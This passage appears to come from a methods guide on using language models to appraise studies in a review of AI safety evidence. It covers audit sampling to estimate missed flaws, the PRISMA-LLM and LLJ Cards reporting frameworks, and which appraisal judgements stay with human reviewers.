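The audit is mainly useful for estimating how many of the other 120 studies are flawed. If 4 of the 50 audited studies are flawed, that is 8%, which suggests about 14 flawed studies among the 170 that the model passed, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 29. The team can also estimate the model's sensitivity on the review's own studies, which no published test can measure. With 18 flawed studies caught and about 14 missed, sensitivity is about 56%, with a plausible range of 38% to 78%.

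Even if an audit finds no flawed studies, as many as eight could remain among the 170. The team should report this possibility instead of describing the list as verified.

If the audit finds missed flaws, the team should look for a common cause. If three of the four studies used a language model as judge without a human check, a person can check the remaining 120 papers for that flaw alone, which is much quicker than appraising them in full. If the four have nothing in common, the team should read more of the studies or report the estimated number of missed flaws alongside its conclusions. Whatever the audit finds, a person should fully appraise the studies that the summary relies on most, such as the only independent test of a safeguard.

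The auditor should not know the model's verdicts, because Kadam found so few errors by reading the model's work. One simple way to do this is to shuffle the 30 flagged studies with the 50 from the audit and give the auditor all 80 without labels.

### Reporting how the team used the model

Readers can't judge a model's appraisals if they don't know which model made them, what input it received and who checked them. Reports often omit this information. Lai and Sousa-Pinto's team examined 229 evaluations, which on a scale from 0 to 1 scored an average of 0.30 for describing the model and 0.12 for protocol information. Two frameworks from September 2026 list what a team should disclose.

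*PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) extends the PRISMA guideline to reviews that use language models. It draws on 888 papers about automating reviews. Since 2023, 38.0% of the papers about software products had reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of the papers about language models. The framework's three parts include a checklist, which covers the system, its task, its inputs and outputs, human oversight, errors and materials for repeating the work. They also include five levels of technical detail to report, for systems ranging from ready-made software to teams of agents. For example, reviewers who use a single prompt should publish the prompt, the model's identity, its settings and the number of repeated runs. Reviewers whose model retrieves passages from each paper should also describe how those passages were selected.

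The third part is how thoroughly to test the model, which depends mainly on what its errors could affect. Zabaleta and Lin expect stronger validation when a model's output can change risk-of-bias judgements or the review's conclusions, when people check little of that output, or when the company that runs the model can alter it. A simple chatbot prompt used to decide which safety studies to trust would therefore need more testing than an elaborate system used only to polish the text.

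*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides 45 questions for any use of a language model as a judge. Its five cards cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Several questions cover points that a review report could easily omit, including what the criteria miss, whether the team changed the criteria after tuning the model, and when it decided to stop tuning. The cards also cover what harm a wrong result could cause.

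The PRISMA extension and the cards both cover model details. The PRISMA extension follows the stages of a review, so it suits the methods section, while the cards are more useful when the team is still designing its questions. Neither set of researchers seems to have tested whether their framework makes reviews more accurate, and a complete report can still describe a bad procedure. For an appraisal of safety studies, the report should at least include the agreement between the two people in the pilot, how stable the answers to each question were across runs, the number of disagreements and how people settled them, and the audit counts.

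### Judgements to leave with people

Models are already useful for finding stated facts, drafting answers with quotations and flagging ratings that deserve a second look. These uses require less reliability than unsupervised work does. Zabaleta and Lin classed 118 papers on language models as wholly positive about them, but 52% of those papers reported that the system fell short of the reliability or performance its task required.

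People should decide whether a test represents the harm the researchers describe. A model can list arguments for both sides once two people have recorded their answers.

People should also decide whether a missing detail undermines the result, because that requires knowing how such studies usually go wrong. Sometimes it is best to ask the researchers for the detail.

If an appraisal would remove a study from the summary or sharply reduce its weight, a person should decide whether to accept it, because readers may never learn that the study existed. A person should also decide the final grade for a body of evidence. Policy Atlas can calculate this grade by rule because its users accept a ranking of study types, but AI safety has no such ranking. If a model drafts the grade, a person who has read the main studies should write down their own grade before seeing the draft.
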